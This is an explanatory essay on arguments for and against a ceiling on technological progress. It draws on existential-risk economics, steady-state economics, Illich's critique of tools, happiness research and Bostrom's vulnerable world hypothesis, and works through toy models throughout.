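# Should Technology Have a Ceiling? Arguments for an Optimal Level of Technological Progress, and the Objections

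## What a ceiling on technology means

A technology ceiling is a level of technological capability that a society resolves not to exceed. People have long argued about whether knowledge and tools should keep advancing indefinitely. Most economists regard such progress as the main source of rising living standards and see no reason to choose a stopping point. A smaller number of philosophers, economists and environmental writers think technology has a best level, or at least a highest safe one, and that a society which reaches it should stay there. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) is an economic study of how the speed of development affects the odds of human survival. It traces the worry back at least to the environmentalism of the early 1970s and notes a similar worry in recent calls to pause work on artificial intelligence, but argues that it is mostly mistaken.

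### Level, rate and direction

A society's technology level is how much it can do with its knowledge and tools. Economic models usually write it as a single number, A. In one of their models, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set A equal to the most that people could consume at a given date if they gave up nothing for safety. Actual consumption may be lower, because a government may ban a risky production process or spend money on detecting pandemics. Since A measures ability rather than use, a country that knows how to build a weapon but chooses not to has not lowered its A.

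Representing the level of technology as a single number, A, leaves out a good deal. In *The Economics of the Steady State*, the American economist Herman Daly (1974) complained that nobody can directly measure the supposed exponential growth of technology, and that economists only infer it from the growth in production, depletion and pollution that technology made possible. A rule such as "no higher than A = 10" therefore has no practical meaning until somebody turns it into a list of things that nobody may build. The number is still useful for understanding how the argument is structured.

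The rate of progress is how fast the level of technology rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to care about the rate separately from the level: if a century of progress arrived within a decade, people would face a similar range of opportunities and problems with far less time to handle them. This argument supports slowing progress but doesn't by itself support stopping it.

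The direction of technological progress is which technologies arrive and in what order. In *On the value of advancing progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) contrasts bringing all progress forward with advancing some kinds relative to others, which changes "where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". Differential technological development is the policy of changing direction by speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

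Unlike a pause, a speed limit or a ban on one technology, a ceiling fixes a level that the society never passes. Suppose a society stands at A = 8 and gains 2 points a decade. With a ceiling at 10, it reaches 10 after ten years and stays there. If it instead pauses for ten years first, it reaches 10 after twenty years and then keeps rising. With a speed limit of 1 point a decade, it also reaches 10 after twenty years, but it goes on to reach 20 after 120 years instead of 60. A ban on one technology closes one route to a higher A, but A may still rise through others.

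Here, a halt means a lasting stop at a ceiling that people chose, while stagnation means any lasting end to progress, chosen or not. Daly (2008) makes a similar distinction in economics in *A Steady-State Economy*, treating a growth economy that has failed to grow as very different from an economy designed to stay level.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out that "carrying on as we are" can mean keeping a constant state, a constant trend, or even a constant change in the trend. A society whose capability grew by 2 percent a year for a thousand years would have kept a constant trend, but its capability would have multiplied about 400 million times. Only a constant state amounts to a ceiling, and Baum and colleagues think complete stasis is unlikely.

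### An optimal level and a stable one

To call a technology level optimal is to say that it is an interior optimum, a best value that lies between the extremes, so that both less and more are worse. A toy example shows what that involves. Let the value of living for a year at technology level A be

V(A) = ln A − 0.1A.

The logarithm stands for the benefits of technology, which keep growing but by less with each step. The second term stands for harms that grow in proportion to the level of technology. The slope of the curve is 1/A − 0.1, which is positive below A = 10, zero at 10 and negative above it. Value is 1.11 at A = 5, peaks at 1.30 at A = 10, and falls to 1.00 at A = 20.

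The peak depends on the assumed curve. If the harm term is halved to 0.05A, the best level moves to 20, and if it is removed, there is no best level. A less obvious change weakens the case for stopping more. If the original curve holds up to A = 20 but harms then stop growing, perhaps because defensive inventions have caught up, value starts to rise again and exceeds the old peak beyond about A = 27. A society at 10, or even at 20, would have seen the same evidence under either curve. The dispute over a ceiling is thus largely about a part of the curve that no society has reached, and defenders of endless progress are also making a claim about that part.

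An advocate of a ceiling does not have to find the exact optimum, though. Daly suggested that the optimum size of an economy may be a broad plateau, where any point is as good as another as long as people stay away from the edge. The toy curve is similarly flat near its peak, with value staying within 5 percent of its maximum anywhere between A = 7 and A = 14.

An optimal level of technology is not necessarily stable, meaning that a society that reaches it may not stay there. Going past the top of the curve leaves everyone taken together worse off, but a single firm or state may still gain if it keeps most of the benefit and others bear most of the harm. In *Herman Daly and the Steady-State Economy*, a history of the idea, Victor recounts that the economist Kenneth Boulding thought the critical question, whatever a society tries to keep stationary, was what mechanism keeps it so. Boulding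 thought such mechanisms might be draconian or largely voluntary, and he warned of "mafia-type" societies in which government mainly moves income from the weak to the powerful. Daly ranked stability above optimality, writing that people who knew the best level but could not stay at it would merely "recognize and wave goodbye to the optimum as we grow through it".

### The argument in four premises

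Put together, the case for a ceiling needs four premises.

1. Past some level, more technology makes things worse.
2. People can recognise that level in time.
3. Some arrangement can hold the relevant actors there.
4. Holding there is better than going on, and better than changing the order in which inventions arrive.

"Worse" in premise 1 covers both people living less well and catastrophe becoming more likely, and evidence for one may not support the other. A person can also accept premise 1 but reject the ceiling by doubting any of the other premises.

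Premise 2 depends heavily on the words "in time". Daly observed that a society unable to define its optimum may still discover one day that it has grown beyond it. That discovery may come soon enough for a stock of buildings or cars, because the stock can shrink again. Knowledge is harder to get rid of, so late recognition is less useful. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that he thinks the benefits of technology as a whole have far exceeded its everyday risks, but that humanity has had too few generations of rapid progress to know what a once-a-century disaster looks like. Nor can humanity learn about the worst disasters by trial and error, because it would not get a second trial. A good record is therefore compatible both with a dangerous level just ahead and with no such level.

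Premise 3 has troubled even people who liked the idea of ending economic growth. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill cared little for further increases of production in rich countries, but he granted that a country must not fall much behind its neighbours if it is to keep its independence secure. By that reasoning, if one country keeps advancing, its neighbours must too.

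Premise 4 is comparative, and people leave it unstated more often than the others. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that no technology is incompatible with civilisation in every context, and that only certain orderings of discovery are dangerous. In its example, strict surveillance of laboratories might contain the threat of bioterrorism, but so might cheap, effective vaccines or better protective equipment. If the assumption is right, a badly placed ceiling could leave a society with a biological weapon but no vaccine against it. The assumption may be wrong, since some technologies may have no effective defence. Even so, a defender of the ceiling has to explain why stopping technological progress is better than changing the order of discoveries.

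Doubts about speeding up progress do not settle premise 4 in favour of a ceiling. Ord argues that bringing all progress forward could be bad if it also brings forward humanity's end, but he leaves open whether it does. He adds that his reasoning does not directly undermine the separate claim that progress is better than stasis.

### Hazard rates, and two kinds of danger

Many arguments for a ceiling are about survival, and for these the toy curve is too simple, because it gives the value of one year and contains no chance of disaster. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per year that such a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard rate up over time gives the cumulative risk, X. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the standard formula for the chance of survival,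 S:

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt.

When the hazard rate is constant, X is the rate times the number of years. A rate of 0.1 percent a year for 1,000 years gives X = 1 and S = e^(−1), a 37 percent chance of survival. The same rate leaves about a 90 percent chance over one century and roughly one chance in 22,000 over ten thousand years. Under any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, but a falling rate can leave a lasting chance of survival. If the hazard started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every century, X would never exceed 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82 percent.

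The 0.1 percent is only an illustration. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard to humanity is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species.

Whether a halt lowers the hazard rate depends on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up for as long as a society stays in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry that credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of asteroids. If we cannot deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which to be hit. Transition risk, which the entry also calls step risk, comes from the move to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. In a conference presentation of their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner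 (2025) mentioned frontier virology laboratories and the building of an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of such a model, asked what would happen if growth halted for 1,000 years. In the model, as the commenter read it, the hazard rate would stay constant and the cumulative chance of extinction would keep rising. The commenter instead expected the hazard rate to fall almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Which answer is right depends on the kind of risk. If it is all state risk at 0.1 percent a year, the society has a 37 percent chance of surviving the 1,000 years, but if it is all transition risk, the society is safe once growth stops.

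The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is man-made and man-made risks tend to be of that type. The inference is weak, since nuclear weapons are man-made but have remained dangerous for as long as states have kept arsenals. In a world with both kinds of danger, halting progress removes the risk from new transitions but prolongs the risk from existing technology. This is why the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's study finds that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero once any risky technology exists.

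The hazard rate also changes what "optimal" means. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, measures the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, so duration counts as well as quality. Suppose that in the toy example, stopping at A = 10 means a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year, while stopping at A = 20 means 0.05 percent. Expected survival is then 1,000 years at A = 10 and 2,000 at A = 20. Multiplying by the yearly values of 1.30 and 1.00 gives totals of about 1,300 and 2,000. So although A = 10 is the best level to live at for a year, A = 20 is the better level to stop at permanently, leaving aside the risk of getting there. If the hazard at A = 20 were 0.2 percent instead, its total would be only 500, and stopping at A = 10 would be much better.

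### A stationary economy is not stationary technology

Proposals to keep the economy at a constant size are much older and better developed than proposals to keep technology at a constant level. Writers on technological ceilings often claim the economic proposals as precursors, but the best-known of these limit something other than technology.

Mill devoted a chapter of his *Principles* to the "stationary state", in which capital and population no longer grow. Earlier economists had dreaded it, but he thought it would be, on the whole, a considerable improvement, provided that property was better distributed and people had fewer children. He was "not charmed" by a life of struggling to get on. He wrote that human improvement need not stop when capital and population stop growing. Even the "industrial arts", his phrase for what is now called technology, might advance as successfully as before,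 but inventions would shorten the working day instead of only increasing wealth. He also thought technological progress helped delay the stationary state, since he expected the richest countries to reach it very soon if production stopped improving and their capital stopped flowing abroad.

The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) quotes Mill on this point. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the study around a computer model of population, farm output, industrial output, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The team concluded that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. It proposed a "global equilibrium" in which births equal deaths, investment equals depreciation, and all four rates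 are as low as possible. The permissible level of population and capital depended on how long people wanted the equilibrium to last. For 70 years it might be close to the 1972 level, but for longer periods it would have to be lower. The book sets no such limit on technology, calling technological advance "both necessary and welcome" in equilibrium and asking for better recycling, solar energy, longer-lasting products and medical advances that reduce the death rate.

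Daly's steady-state economy has the same structure. He defined it by constant stocks of people and physical wealth, which a society maintains at a chosen level with as little throughput (the flow of raw materials in and waste out) as it can manage. Progress then means getting more service from the same stock, or maintaining the stock with less material. He said explicitly that the definition does not imply static technology, and he allowed the chosen level to move as technical and moral change opened new possibilities. One of his proposals was for the government to auction quotas on resource extraction. He expected the higher resource prices to push inventors toward resource-saving methods and renewable energy. In the terms set out above, this is a cap on material use together with a policy on the direction of progress.

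Technology might not keep advancing in a stationary economy. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist whose work on entropy influenced Daly, pointed to quasi-stationary societies such as those of the Middle Ages, in which, by his account, the arts and sciences had practically stagnated. This is weak evidence against Mill, because the stagnation may have caused the lack of growth. On Mill's own theory, a society that stops inventing soon stops growing. *The Limits to Growth* gives examples on the other side, such as the first experiments in genetics, which took place in a quiet monastery. These few examples do not settle much, but the question bears on the ceiling because, if Georgescu-Roegen was right, a society that limited its economy might end up with stationary technology without having decided to.

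The steady-state literature supplies something close to premise 1. Daly called growth "uneconomic" when the resources and well-being lost to extra production are worth more than the extra goods. This corresponds to the toy curve past its peak, with output in place of technology. To turn it into an argument for a ceiling on technology, one would have to show that greater ability does harm even when output stays fixed. That claim is closer to the view of the social critic Ivan Illich, who held that tools defeat their own purpose once they pass certain thresholds.

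## Whether more technology still makes lives better

Premise 1, that technology past some level makes things worse, does not require a catastrophe. As technology advances, people's lives could stop improving at some point and later get worse. Only the later decline would give a society something to gain by stopping. If well-being merely levels off, further progress wastes effort, and stopping would sacrifice little but would not make lives better. Critics of technology have generally had better evidence for levelling off than for decline.

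### Illich's two watersheds

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich argued that large institutions pass two turning points, which he called watersheds. At the first, new knowledge begins to solve a clearly stated problem, and people can measure the improvement. After the second, the institution does more harm than good, although its professionals still report progress by standards they set themselves.

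His main example was medicine. He put its first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease of the time began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Clean water, quinine and insulin belong to this phase. He put the second in the mid-1950s. By then doctors faced drug-resistant microbes and genetic damage from prenatal X-rays, and extending sick lives cost far more than healing people. Professionals had also taken over the care of the sick from mothers, aunts and friends. He said his argument did not strictly depend on either date.

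Economic statistics would not record that last loss. *The Thought of Ivan Illich*, an essay from the anarchist think tank C4SS, explains Illich's term "vernacular work", meaning unpaid activities that sustain people outside the market. When a paid nurse replaces an aunt at the bedside, measured output rises by the nurse's wage even if the patient is no better off.

Illich wrote that medicine approached the second watershed when the marginal utility of further professionalisation declined, and passed it when further professional control meant more suffering for more people. Those two events can be far apart. In the toy curve V(A) = ln A − 0.1A, the benefit of each further step shrinks from the start, but the total keeps rising until A = 10. Illich had plenty of evidence of diminishing returns, but such evidence does not show that the peak is near.

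His evidence that medicine had passed the peak is weaker. He said that society has no quantitative standard for adding up illusion, loneliness, social control and prolonged suffering, so the claim is hard to establish or refute. Deaths are easier to count, and American life expectancy at birth rose from about 70 years in 1955 to about 79 in 2019. He had an answer to such figures, crediting most of the earlier fall in mortality to sanitation, agriculture and changed attitudes, and little to doctors. But sanitation and agriculture are technology too, so even if he was right about doctors, his answer doesn't support a ceiling on technology.

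Illich also did not want society to know less. He admired China's "barefoot doctors", lay health workers who took short courses and then provided modern medical care, such as immunisation, first aid and birth control, where they lived. He wanted communities to restrict particular tools through temporary agreements that they would keep adjusting. In the toy model, these agreements limit how people use their technology, and A itself could keep rising.

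### How fast is a car?

*Energy and Equity* (Illich, 1973) quantified the second watershed for transport. Illich wrote that the model American man spends more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he works to pay for it, and travels 7,500 miles. That is 4.7 miles an hour, not much faster than walking. The 1,600 hours come to 4.4 hours a day, or 27 percent of his waking life. In countries without a transport industry, he wrote, people spend 3 to 8 percent of their time getting around.

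He gave no breakdown of the 1,600 hours, but one can check what they require. His total works out at 12.8 minutes for each mile. Leaving aside chores such as parking, the time a mile costs is

minutes per mile = 60/v + 60c/w,

where v is the average driving speed in miles an hour, c the cost of the car per mile and w the driver's take-home pay per hour. At 25 miles an hour the driving takes 2.4 minutes, so the other 10.4 minutes have to come from chores and from earning the money.

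Effective speed depends heavily on the driver's pay, as some invented but plausible figures show. A driver who takes home $20 an hour and whose car costs 60 cents a mile works 1.8 minutes to pay for each mile. Adding 2.4 minutes of driving makes 4.2 minutes a mile, or about 14 miles an hour. A driver with the same car who takes home $8 an hour works 4.5 minutes a mile and effectively travels at under 9 miles an hour. Even without time spent on parking, queueing and visiting garages, a driver who took home about $3.50 an hour would be down to Illich's estimate of 4.7 miles an hour. The $20 driver would have to spend around 1,000 hours a year on those chores to be that slow. Illich's estimate therefore looks too low for most car owners, though perhaps not for the poorest.

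The calculation does support his complaint about inequality. A cyclist who averages 10 miles an hour at 5 cents a mile has an effective speed of 9 to 10 miles an hour at either wage. So the car is faster than the bicycle for the well-paid worker and slightly slower for the low-paid one. A writer for Resilience, an environmental website, applied the same calculation to the costs of driving in the mid-1980s and concluded that living without a car saved time.

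Is there a best speed, as Illich believed? If the cost per mile stays fixed, a faster car always helps, though by less and less, because effective speed can never exceed w/c (33 miles an hour for the $20 driver). A peak appears only if speed itself is expensive. He said that it is, since faster vehicles need more fuel, more costly tracks and more space. Suppose, then, that cost per mile rises in proportion to speed, so that c = kv. The hours spent on a mile are then 1/v + kv/w, which is lowest at

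v* = √(w/k).

With pay of $20 an hour and k at 1.25 cents, the best speed is 40 miles an hour. If pay quadruples, the best speed doubles. If engineers halve k instead, it rises to about 57. Under these assumptions there is an optimal speed, but it rises as people get richer and machines get better. Illich placed his threshold at 15 miles an hour and thought the critical level of energy use was largely independent of the technology in use, but a single driver's time budget gives no reason to think so.

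Illich's second argument concerns how drivers affect everybody else. In a hypothetical town, the shops are half a mile from most homes, ten minutes away on foot. Once most residents own cars, the shops move to a cheaper site five miles out, twelve minutes away by car and 100 on foot. Everyone now needs a car, and the trip is no quicker than before. Illich called this a radical monopoly, meaning that an industrial product has become the only practical way to meet a need that people used to meet for themselves. According to *Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence* (2022), a commentary on his work, he thought that users' good intentions could not fix such a tool, and that some tools also interfere with others, as cars do with bicycles.

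In a town like that, miles travelled are a poor measure of how useful transport is. Some of the 7,500 miles exist only because cars pushed destinations apart, so counting them overstates the car's benefit. Other miles take the driver to a better job or a specialist hospital, and a figure in miles per hour leaves out those benefits. By Illich's percentages, people without vehicles spend roughly 175 to 470 hours a year travelling. At four miles an hour, they cover between 700 and 1,900 miles, so the American goes at least four times as far. Whether the extra distance is worth the extra hours depends on where it takes people, which Illich did not try to measure.

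### Goods that not everyone can have

The radical monopoly is a case in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. *Social Limits to Growth*, by the economist Fred Hirsch (1976), describes a broader class of such cases. It distinguishes material goods, which industry can keep producing in larger quantities, from positional goods, which are scarce because of their place in society or lose their value as more people use them. Secluded beaches and senior jobs are both positional goods.

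Suppose a town has 20 good jobs and 100 people who want them. At first, 20 people get the jobs after studying three years each for a degree, or 60 years in total. The town grows richer, and 60 people can now afford the same degree. Employers can no longer tell the candidates apart, so they start to ask for a further two-year qualification, which 20 people obtain. Filling the same 20 jobs now takes 220 years of study. Average income has risen, but part of the increase has gone into competing for the same number of jobs.

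The example assumes that studying teaches nothing useful. If the graduates are better at their jobs, the whole town gains something from the extra years of study. Technology also makes some goods that were once positional more widely available. Recordings let millions of people hear a performance that used to reach one hall, and a fast railway brings more houses within reach of the city centre.

In an experiment reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) came close to measuring a trap of this kind. They asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok for four weeks. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave while everyone else stayed, but they were willing to pay $28 to have all the students at their college, themselves included, leave together. The product seems to have had negative value for these users overall.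 Each still had a good reason to keep using it, and that use would have appeared as a benefit in ordinary market data.

Stopping technology would not necessarily end the contest. *Lifestyle Tradeoffs and the Decline of Societal Well-being* (2015) describes a computer simulation in which people trade inconspicuous well-being, such as rest, for the conspicuous kind that others can see. In the original version, average well-being falls over time. Another version adds economic and technological progress, which reduces the time and effort that conspicuous gains require. Slow progress does not stop the decline, but fast enough progress reverses it. Slowdowns in growth may therefore do disproportionate harm to average well-being, according to the paper.

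A simulation proves little about actual societies, but the mechanism makes sense. If technology stops advancing but people still want to outdo their neighbours, they go on competing for a total that no longer grows. In the town with 20 good jobs, a halt would not shorten anybody's studies. Limiting the competition itself might, for example by barring employers from asking for degrees that a job does not need.

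### Getting used to it

In *The Sceptical Optimist*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2015) argued that technological progress improves well-being, but by much less than enthusiasts expect. People form their expectations around the technology they grow up with. An adult who gets a first smartphone may be delighted, but a child born ten years later regards the phone as ordinary and wants something better. The delight disappears as one generation replaces another, even if no one tires of the phone.

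This would explain why the benefits of technology look larger from another era. A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, argues that people judge other eras by imagining themselves sent there. A modern person would be miserable in the 13th century and ecstatic to wake up among the technologies of *Star Trek*, but people born in those times would feel neither misery nor ecstasy. *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) likewise advises readers to temper their hopes of what technological breakthroughs will do for well-being, even when they happen.

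How far does this support a ceiling? Suppose that a person's satisfaction depends only on how today's technology compares with that of her youth, so that

s = ln(A now / A in youth).

If A grows at 2 percent a year and her youth was 30 years ago, s is about 0.6, whether A is 10 or 10,000. The level of technology makes no difference in this model, which is an extreme form of Agar's point, but the rate of progress does. After a halt, s would fall to zero over the next 30 years as people who had grown up with the final technology replaced those who remembered something worse. Complete adaptation to the level is thus an argument against stopping. If people also get used to the pace of improvement, a halt does them no lasting harm, but they gain nothing from it either, so an advocate of the ceiling still has to name a harm that people do not get used to.

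Adaptation also has limits, so Agar's argument fits phones and cars much better than pain relief. Surgery without an anaesthetic hurts whatever the patient grew up with, and parents probably did not find the death of a child ordinary, even in centuries when many children died.

The best-known study of adaptation is small. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 22 winners of large prizes, who rated their happiness at 4.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for 22 people from the same area. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) used a far stronger design in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Because chance decided who won how much, differences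 between winners of large and small prizes can be attributed to the money. Winners of larger prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading after a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

So people do not adapt fully to wealth. But a lottery winner becomes richer than the neighbours, while technological progress tends to make the neighbours richer too. The Swedish result cannot show how much of the pleasure comes from having more and how much from having more than others.

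### What people say about their lives

Separating the two requires looking at whole countries over time, as the economist Richard Easterlin did in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). Within each country he studied, richer people were happier on average. Yet Americans reported no clear rise in happiness between 1946 and 1970, although incomes had grown a great deal. Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022) sums up this "Easterlin paradox" as a link between happiness and income that appears at any one time but not over time. The data come from interviews in which people say how happy they are, rate their satisfaction with life from one to ten, or place themselves on the Cantril ladder, an imagined ladder whose top step is the best possible life.

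Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their income against that of others, so raising everyone's income together does little to make them happier. This extends the contest Hirsch described to consumption as a whole.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) challenged the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, using surveys from many more countries. They found that average well-being rises by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations for each unit increase in the logarithm of income per person, and that the slope is similar between countries and within them. If only relative income mattered, rich countries would not be happier than poor ones. They also re-examined Japan, a standard example of growth without happiness, and found that the survey agency had changed its questions several times. When they compared only answers to the same question, satisfaction had mostly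 risen with income. They agreed that the United States remained an exception.

Easterlin and colleagues (2010) replied in *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* that such findings mix up short and long periods. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so any short series shows a link with income. Across 37 countries, over periods of 12 to 34 years, they found no significant relation between how fast an economy grew and how much happier its people became.

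Some of this disagreement is about what the data can show. If the slope is 0.35 and one country grows a percentage point faster than another for 20 years, its income rises about 22 percent relative to the other's, which should raise its relative well-being by 0.07 standard deviations. Changes in politics, unemployment or the wording of a question can easily hide a difference that small. With a few dozen countries, studies would often find "no significant relation" even if Stevenson and Wolfers were right. The American case is harder to explain this way, because income per person there has more than doubled since the early 1970s. That should have raised well-being by around a quarter of a standard deviation, but the surveys show no such rise.

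One possible explanation for flat happiness ratings is that people have changed what they mean by their answers. Someone who rated their life a seven in 2000 may have had a better life than someone who gave the same rating in 1960, because the best life people could imagine had also improved. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025) tried to correct for this with old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present life and their life some years before. Suppose the average rating is 6 in one survey and 6 again five years later, but people in the second survey rate their earlier life at 5.5. The published series is flat, even though the respondents report an improvement of half a point. By linking many such comparisons, Prati and Senik concluded that American well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, about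 in line with income, health and education.

The correction relies on people remembering correctly, and Prati and Senik's own *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) gives reason to doubt that they do. It compared what people in Britain, France and Germany had said about their lives with what the same people later remembered. On average, respondents understated their past happiness and so exaggerated their improvement. Some of the hidden American gain may come from that bias. Even so, the flat line in the surveys is much weaker evidence that lives did not improve than it seemed in 1974.

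Newer studies of individuals have also undermined the often-quoted claim that happiness stops rising above a certain income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being*, found that Americans' daily mood stopped improving above an income of about $75,000, although their ratings of life as a whole kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) then used a phone app to ask some 33,000 working Americans how they felt at random moments, and found no plateau. The two sides reanalysed the data together in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found that mood levels off only for about the unhappiest fifth of people and keeps rising with income for everyone else. These studies compare richer and poorer people at one time, so they do not refute Easterlin, but they do count against the idea that people run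 out of uses for money at a modest income.

None of these studies measures technology directly, and income is only a rough substitute for it. Still, if the richest countries had gone well past a peak, we would expect their people to report lower well-being. *Is progress always good?* (Carl and Winegard, 2024) points out that Western Europe and the English-speaking countries report the highest happiness and life satisfaction, and that suicide rates there have fallen or held steady over recent decades. Carl and Winegard think technologies already under way could plausibly bring on a crisis of meaning, but they present this as a future possibility. Comparing countries could also miss the harm from a technology that reached all of them at once, as the smartphone nearly did, because well-being could fall everywhere without changing the ranking.

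### From levelling off to a reason to stop

If Stevenson and Wolfers are right that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, it has no peak. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much satisfaction as going from $1,000 to $2,000, and an economy that grows by 2 percent a year delivers that gain every 35 years. Satisfaction in that economy rises in a straight line over time, and "levelling off" often means only that it flattens when plotted against dollars.

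The logarithm does not rule out an optimum either, since the toy curve contains a logarithm and still peaks because of its harm term. A logarithmic relationship also cannot hold forever on a ten-step ladder, because a logarithm has no upper limit. The case for a best level therefore depends on how large the harm term is, and the income surveys cannot show that for technologies that do not exist yet.

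Yearly averages also leave out the length of life. If people rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and live 70 years, the total is 490. If they live to 79 at the same rating, the total is 553, or 13 percent more, although every annual survey shows the same 7. Illich would have said that many of the added years are sick ones. But even if the last nine years rate only a 3, the total still rises, to 517. Extra years lower the total only if they are worse than not living, and where that point lies on the scale is debatable. If it lies at 5, nine years at 3 are a loss. Surveys also miss part of the benefit to children whom modern medicine saves, because children who die without it are not counted in the average.

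Poor people also complicate the argument, because they gain more from extra income than rich people do. On a logarithmic curve, an extra $1,000 does about 35 times as much for somebody living on $1,000 a year as for somebody living on $50,000. A ceiling placed where rich people have stopped gaining could therefore be cruel to poor people. This objection works well against a cap on world income but less well against a ceiling on technology, because rich countries show that existing technology is enough to take a person from $1,000 to $50,000, which is more than five and a half doublings. Poor countries would still lose whatever has yet to be invented for them. The World Health Organization recommended its first malaria vaccine only in 2021, and a ceiling set in 2020 would have kept it from the children who most needed it.

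People sometimes argue for a general limit by listing technologies that have made life worse, and Facebook may be one of them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but knew less about the news. Even if Facebook does harm overall, it is one technology among many. Governments took lead out of petrol while engines went on improving, and hardly anybody saw leaded petrol as a reason to limit engineering in general. To show that the overall level of technology is too high, one would have to establish that bad technologies will outweigh good ones among the next inventions, and that people cannot reject the bad ones individually. Radical monopoly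 is the most promising argument for the second claim, because a town rebuilt around cars cannot easily give them up.

### Building the brakes first

The philosopher William MacAskill regards technological stagnation as one of the main threats to the long-term future. (*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a polemic against his views, objects that the word "stagnation" disparages any society that chooses not to grow.) Some philosophers reply that even if technology greatly improved lives in the past, more of it may stop doing so at some point, and may have done so already. In that case, they argue, concern for the far future is a reason against further technological progress, since a change for the worse could affect a great many generations. They therefore recommend that society develop the ability to slow, stop or even roll back some technology.

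The case for brakes requires fewer assumptions than the case for a ceiling, because nobody has to know today where the best level is or believe that it is close. Suppose life now has a value of 1 a year, and the next wave of technology is equally likely to raise it to 1.1 or lower it to 0.9. Without brakes, the expected value is 1. If society can always return to its old level when things go badly, the expected value is 1.05, even though there is a 50% chance it never uses the brakes.

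Real brakes would sometimes fail, and people would sometimes apply them by mistake. If society stops a fraction d of the bad waves and a fraction e of the good ones, the expected value becomes

1 + 0.05(d − e).

The capability is worth having only if people recognise harmful technologies more often than they mistake useful ones for harmful, and if it costs less to build and maintain than it saves. The first condition is hard to meet if Agar is right, because people who grow up with a harmful technology will think it normal and may never ask to be rid of it, which lowers d. Opponents of a new technology also tend to be loudest when it first appears, before anyone has got used to its benefits, which raises e.

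Rolling back a technology is also harder than stopping its advance. People keep the knowledge, so a rollback only reduces use, and even that can cause hardship. In the town whose shops moved five miles out, a ban on cars would leave residents with a walk of an hour and forty minutes to the shops until they moved back. Limits work best early, before people have rearranged their lives around a technology, but that is also when people know least about how it will affect them.

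## Dangerous inventions and the choice between a general halt and selective limits

When technology makes life gradually worse, people have time to notice and change course, but a single catastrophic invention might not give them that chance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn one yet, and he credits luck rather than careful policy.

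### What the urn argument assumes

In the simplest version, nobody can tell the colour of a ball before drawing it, and nobody can put it back, because people cannot un-invent things. So if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

Bostrom doesn't estimate the danger per draw, but an invented figure shows how a small one builds up. If every draw has a chance p of being black, the chance of getting through n draws is

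S = (1 − p)^n.

If each draw has a 1 percent chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 100 draws is 37 percent, since 0.99^100 = 0.37. With a risk of 0.1 percent per draw, the chance of survival is 90 percent, and with a risk of 5 percent it is below 1 percent.

Time does not appear in this formula. A society that makes 100 draws has a 37 percent chance of surviving them, whether it draws once a year or once a decade. All the danger is transition risk, so slowing down only postpones it. The only way to reduce it is to draw fewer balls, so in this form the urn looks like an argument for a ceiling.

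The calculation assumes that black balls exist. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the urn holds none should put the chance of surviving 100 draws at 68 percent, and that figure never drops below 50 percent, however many draws follow. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

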